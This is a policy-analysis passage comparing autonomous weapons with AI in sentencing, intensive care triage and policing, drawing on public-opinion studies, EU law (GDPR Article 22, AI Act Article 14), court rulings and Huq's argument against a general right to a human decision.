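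The rule that the dignity objection led to may be a better arrangement. It would let a machine call off an attack but allow only a person to choose the target. Arkin's ethical governor is already designed to block attacks, and Howard notes that it could warn a human operator who was about to commit a war crime. Used this way, it would provide much of what Arkin hopes to gain from better sensors and calmer judgement, without letting a machine choose whom to kill. In the invented example, if blocking software reduced the number of civilians killed by people from 40 to 30, a ban on the autonomous weapon would no longer result in more civilian deaths.

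## Do the same reasons apply to AI in courts, hospitals and public offices?

Soldiers may lawfully kill an enemy fighter, whereas the state owes much more to a defendant awaiting sentence or a patient who needs a ventilator. Anyone who objects to machines making grave decisions would therefore expect that objection to be at least as strong in courts and hospitals. But civilians also have courts of appeal and elected legislatures, which may already do what campaigners hope public conscience will do in war.

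### What people accept outside war

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, asked people in the United States and Canada who should decide about parole, surgery, driving and drone strikes. In the parole study, participants rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for a supercomputer or a committee of experts and community representatives to decide. The committee averaged 3.42 and the computer 1.80. In a medical study, a doctor or a computer decided to operate on a boy hit by a car. The operation could save him from paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him. Even when participants read that it had succeeded, they rated the doctor as decision-maker at 3.43 and the computer at 2.71. That gap is less than half the gap for parole, but the two are not strictly comparable because nobody in the parole study learned how a decision turned out.

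When participants had to choose between the doctor and the computer, 7% chose the computer if both had a 75% success rate, but 72% did if the computer's rate was 95%. Most Americans in the drone experiment likewise gave up their preference for a human pilot once the machine was safer. But a higher success rate made no significant difference when separate groups rated just the doctor or just the computer, so the comparison has to be explicit. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 people a compromise, 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone to decide, and 4 wanted the computer to decide.

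This aversion doesn't appear in every experiment. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, found that more than 1,000 American adults judged people and AI systems similarly in identical situations. People may object more to putting a machine in charge than to what it does.

In 2025, Harvard researchers Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults about automating ordinary jobs. Each person rated ten occupations from a list of 940, first with current AI in mind and then imagining AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a person. The share of occupations that the public would automate rose from 30% to 58%, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Most resistance was therefore about performance. But 12% of occupations stayed off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant, according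 to *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the paper's abstract.

The post also lists repugnance scores on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and file clerks 2.17. Administrative law judges and hearing officers, who rule on matters such as disability benefits, scored 5.62, just above athletes at 5.52. Each occupation had only about 25 raters, so the exact order means little. A high score doesn't necessarily reflect concern about grave decisions, since a robot athlete would make a race pointless without harming anyone. People may reject an AI judge for a different reason, and their opposition may be hard to change. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents of AI in law disregarded its risks and benefits.

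People seem more accepting of AI in public offices. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (not) use AI?*, asked 100 people about AI in several jobs. About 58% thought that an AI that interviews people to decide whether they qualify for government benefits should exist, compared with 52% for an AI lawyer and 38% for an AI primary school teacher. People who rejected a use were more likely to appeal to a rule, such as that it was inherently wrong. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, had 589 Americans rate uses from a list of 100, which included letting AI decide criminal sentences. They could predict a use's acceptability very accurately from how many people thought it risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. People evidently judge civilian AI by both its consequences and their principles,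 as they do weapons.

None of these studies directly tests whether people object more to a machine that kills enemies or to one that sentences criminals. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment that does. They planned to randomly assign about 1,500 Americans to read about autonomous weapons or AI judges, with or without a person who authorises each decision or can override it. Participants first choose between the human system and the AI with no sign that their results differ, which comes close to outcome parity. The researchers then describe an AI that is 1% better, then 5%, and so on up to 100%, until the participant accepts it or has refused every offer. To check that participants mean what they say, the researchers also let them give up part of a small bonus to raise or cut a donation to a group that opposes the technology.

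Chan and Kurtis planned to finish collecting answers in May 2026, but no results appear to be public yet. If the share of people who refuse every offer is higher for judges than for weapons, the principled objection that campaigners associate with war is stronger in civilian life.

### What the law already requires

European law already restricts some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects their legal position or has a similarly significant effect. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give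 their point of view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

These exceptions suggest that Article 22 is mainly meant to protect people's chance to contest a decision. If automated decisions violated dignity, it would be strange to allow them whenever a loan contract required one. Anyone in the EU can also consent to an automated decision, whereas France did not let Manuel Wackenheim consent to what it saw as a violation of his dignity.

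Organisations can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign off every answer the computer gives, the way a weapons operator might approve every target. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores that a German company, SCHUFA, sold to banks. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. The campaign network EDRi objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that they would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they now have to negotiate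 a final text. The existing article applies until they do.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override it and stop it. The rule is mostly about accuracy and safety, since its stated purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that help judges apply the law or help officials decide who gets benefits. The duties for these systems don't apply yet. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU gave final approval to amendments that postponed them to December 2027.

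The Act's preamble adds that AI may support judges but that a human must still make the final decision. The preamble isn't binding, but this is the closest either law comes to principled opposition, because the requirement doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. The Act will also require a human overseer for software that advises a magistrate, but it exempts systems for purely military use, including drones that kill.

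Courts have mostly asked whether the judge, rather than the software, made the decision. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. Its maker kept the method secret, and Loomis complained that he couldn't challenge it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016, partly because he could check the answers and records that went into the score. But it held that judges may not use scores to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must receive written warnings about the scores' weaknesses. These limits rest on accuracy and on the defendant's right to an individual sentence.

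A Colombian judge consulted ChatGPT about whether a health insurer should waive fees for an autistic child. In 2024 the country's Constitutional Court let his ruling stand because he had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot. It also held that AI cannot replace a judge's own reasoning, and that judges must disclose their use of it so that the parties can object. The Court's reasoning thus includes both a principle about who may judge and a concern that the parties be able to contest the use of AI.

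### Three decisions compared with war

The table compares the front-line fighter with three civilians whose fate a machine might decide.

| | Enemy fighter | Defendant facing sentence | Patient needing the last bed | Suspect facing a police robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person consent? | No | Only if a human judge is a real alternative | Not usually at the time, but the public can agree to rules beforehand | No |
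| Is there an appeal? | No | Yes, to a higher court | Seldom in time | No, only an inquiry afterwards |
| Is the harm reversible? | No | Partly, since a court can release a prisoner but not return lost years | No | No |
| Can one legislature make rules for both sides? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

#### An AI judge

Suppose the law allows between two and eight years in prison for a fraud, and an AI trained on thousands of earlier cases chooses the sentence. The AI would probably be more consistent than human judges. In a 1974 study, researchers gave fifty American federal judges the same files. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. A defendant sentenced by a harsh judge has a serious complaint, and respect for human judgement isn't enough to justify such differences.

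But consistent decisions can still be wrong. An investigator can often find out whether a drone hit a fighter or a farmer, but nobody can check in the same way whether a sentence for fraud was correct. An AI that matches the average judge has learned what judges do, including any bias they share. If it departs from the average, nobody can show that it has improved on them. Outcome parity is therefore hard even to define for sentencing, except for narrow predictions such as whether someone will reoffend.

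The dignity argument is also stronger in court than in war. A judge who sentences an offender tells her, on behalf of the community, how seriously she did wrong, while a soldier who shoots an enemy conveys no such message. An AI that cannot blame anyone probably can't convey the community's blame. Mercy matters more in court too. A soldier may spare a fighter but doesn't owe him a hearing, whereas a judge in an American federal court must invite the defendant to speak before passing sentence. Her right to ask for leniency is worth little if the listener can't understand what prison would do to her.

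Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez!*, ran an experiment with 793 students in Switzerland about AI that decides criminal cases. Both the impersonal application of rules and the capacity to understand people's feelings affected whether the students thought the AI permissible. Those who cared most about contact with other people were especially put off by its lack of empathy.

A state could let defendants choose between an AI judge and a human one. The Berlin School of Economics describes studies of controversial market transactions in which opposition fell when the vulnerable party had a genuine right to refuse. Such a right might also make AI judges more acceptable, but only if defendants could realistically use it. A defendant who can see an AI judge today or wait eight months in jail for a human one will choose the AI, even if she objects to it.

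An appeal helps only if a judge considers the case afresh. A judge who starts from the AI's figure and looks for an obvious mistake may do little more than the clerk who follows a credit score. It would be better for the judge to choose the sentence and the software to flag it if it is much harsher than usual. This resembles the rule that lets a machine call off an attack but not choose the target. It also fits an experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), in which 302 people preferred AI more for checking whether others had followed moral rules than for making moral decisions.

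#### The last intensive care bed

Suppose two patients need the only free bed in intensive care, and an AI assigns it to the one more likely to survive. The case for requiring a human to choose is weaker here than in court, even though the other patient may die as a result and has no time to appeal.

Unlike an enemy fighter, a patient gains when a machine makes better decisions. Before anyone falls ill, nobody knows who will need the last bed, so everyone has a better chance of living if the hospital gives it to the patient who will benefit most. The hospital isn't trying to harm the patient who doesn't get the bed. It isn't condemning him either, so he has less need than a defendant for a person who understands him to make the decision.

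Doctors already rely on numbers when deciding who gets scarce treatment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals planned to ration ventilators using scores that measure how badly a patient's organs are failing. Since 2018, a formula has ranked many of the patients waiting for a liver in Britain by how much it predicts a transplant would extend their lives. Critics found that it tended to rank younger patients low, partly because it counted only the next five years and so left out the decades a young patient might gain.

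The problem with the liver formula was its built-in value judgement about how much future to count. A doctor who approved each result would probably not have noticed the pattern, because it shows up only across many patients. People needed a way to challenge the formula before it decided anyone's place. In a decision about a single bed, a doctor at the bedside is still useful because she may know that a test result belongs to somebody else, but her role there is to improve accuracy.

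Legislatures can make these value judgements in public. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court told parliament to protect disabled people from discrimination when intensive care runs short. Parliament passed a law that let doctors consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival and required two experienced specialists to agree on the choice. Doctors complained that the law interfered with their profession, and in 2025 the court struck it down because it found that the federal parliament lacked the power to make such rules. That leaves the matter to the German states. Still, the people at risk could go to court and force a legislature to act, whereas an enemy soldier has no comparable way to influence the army hunting him.

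#### Police robots

In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, voted 8 to 3 to let the police kill people with robots when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would work. The police had in mind remote-controlled robots carrying explosives, like the one Dallas police used in 2016 to kill a man who had shot five officers dead. Residents protested outside City Hall, and a week later the board voted by the same margin to forbid killing by robot for the time being and sent the issue back to a committee.

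Officers would have controlled the robots, and only senior commanders could have authorised a killing, so campaigners would be wrong to read the reversal as a public revolt against machines that decide who dies. Many opponents worried about heavily armed police and whom they would use the robots against. The reversal shows that killing by robot can disturb people even when a person makes the decision. It also shows how quickly an elected body can respond. But a week of protest is a poor measure of considered opinion, and the board's two votes contradicted each other, so at least one of them didn't reflect that opinion.

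An autonomous police robot would be much harder to defend than the front-line drone, because a suspect, unlike a fighter, has a right to individual judgement. Arkin's point that a robot needn't protect itself favours robot soldiers, but in policing it is a reason to send the robot without a lethal weapon. Officers most often justify a shooting by the danger to themselves. If a suspect threatens only a robot, the police risk only equipment by holding fire, and the law doesn't allow them to kill someone to protect it. A robot might still need a lethal weapon in rare cases, such as when a gunman is about to shoot a hostage and no officer can get there in time, but a remote operator could handle most of these.

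### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Even if people are entitled to a human judge and a human police officer, they may not have a right to have a human make every important decision about them. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued against such a general right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered the usual arguments for it, including those based on accuracy, participation, dignity and the need for reasons, and found that none supports it.

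People are often less accurate than algorithms. Using records of New York City's bail hearings, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an algorithm could have cut crime by released defendants by up to 25% without keeping more people in jail. Human decisions also often offer little participation and little access to the reasons behind them. An official may reject a benefit claim without meeting the claimant, and the reasons people give for their decisions aren't always their real ones.

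Huq also doubted that letting people appeal to a human is harmless. The reviewer may replace a correct result with a wrong one, and people with money and lawyers are more likely to appeal. He suggested that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would do more good. Governments would have to test a system for errors and bias across everyone it affects, which would also protect people who never appeal.

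Michigan's unemployment agency provides evidence for both sides. From 2013 to 2015, its software accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state later reviewed the cases and found that the software had been wrong in 85% of the roughly 40,000 it decided alone. Agency staff had taken some part in about 22,600 others, and 44% of those findings were wrong. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, though they may have handled different kinds of cases, and 44% is still too high to count as adequate protection. Proper testing, which Huq's proposal requires, would have stopped the program before it accused most of these people.

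One reply to Huq is that accuracy across a population isn't enough for an individual. A system can be right about 95% of claimants and still be unable to take into account the unusual fact that makes it wrong about this one. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), therefore defend a right to challenge AI decisions. This right is compatible with most of what Huq wants. A benefits office could let software decide first, provided a claimant can then reach an official with the time, information and authority to change the result.

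Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgement on different grounds in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgement. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be tried under the same law. An AI can't be put on trial, so in their view it can't judge as an equal, however accurate it is. Huq could reply that many human judges have little in common with the people they sentence and will almost certainly never be in their position. That weakens the argument, but even these judges are subject to the law they apply.

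The idea of role reversal is much stronger for a prison sentence than for a parking fine or a housing application. Huq argues persuasively against a general right to a human decision, because most official decisions don't condemn anyone, and many claimants would rather have a correct answer now than wait for a human one. His argument is less convincing for criminal punishment and killing by the police. In both cases the person affected has a claim to individual judgement, and for punishment there is no agreed test that could show a machine's judgement to be better.

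### Does civilian law need a Martens Clause?

The objections to autonomous weapons don't apply equally to all civilian decisions. Doubts about accuracy apply everywhere, but they justify only a provisional limit. The argument about individual judgement is stronger in criminal courts and policing than in war, but it barely applies to allocating hospital beds. Public opposition is also easier to act on than in war, since voters who find AI judges intolerable can ask their own parliament to forbid them, without having to show that existing law already does so or persuade a rival power to agree.

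The Martens Clause exists because states at The Hague couldn't agree on the rules, and no legislature had the authority to settle the question for them. A country with a functioning parliament and courts can settle such questions itself. Its law also tends to contain open-ended standards that courts can apply to machines nobody foresaw. Examples are due process and, in the United States, the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments. A general clause about public conscience would add little to these standards.

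A clause that appealed to public conscience could also harm defendants and prisoners, who are often unpopular and may need protection from the public's moral feelings. If most people came to prefer an AI judge because it gave longer sentences, the clause would support its use. A right to a human judge would protect defendants better because it would apply whatever the majority wanted.

Some people, such as migrants at a state's border and people living under a dictatorship, are subject to a state's decisions but have no say in its laws. Of all civilians, they are in the position most like that of people in war. But a clause in national law would depend on the same government they need protection from. An international treaty that guaranteed human judgement in criminal sentencing and the use of lethal force would give them something more definite to rely on, if the government joined it and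 outsiders could enforce it.

On some readings, the Martens Clause usefully stops governments from treating whatever the law doesn't forbid as permitted. Civilian law can do the same without mentioning conscience. A Californian law of 2021 requires police departments to get an elected body's approval, at a public meeting, before they use certain military equipment, which is why San Francisco's supervisors voted on killer robots. A rule like that gives the public a chance to object before the police use a new machine.
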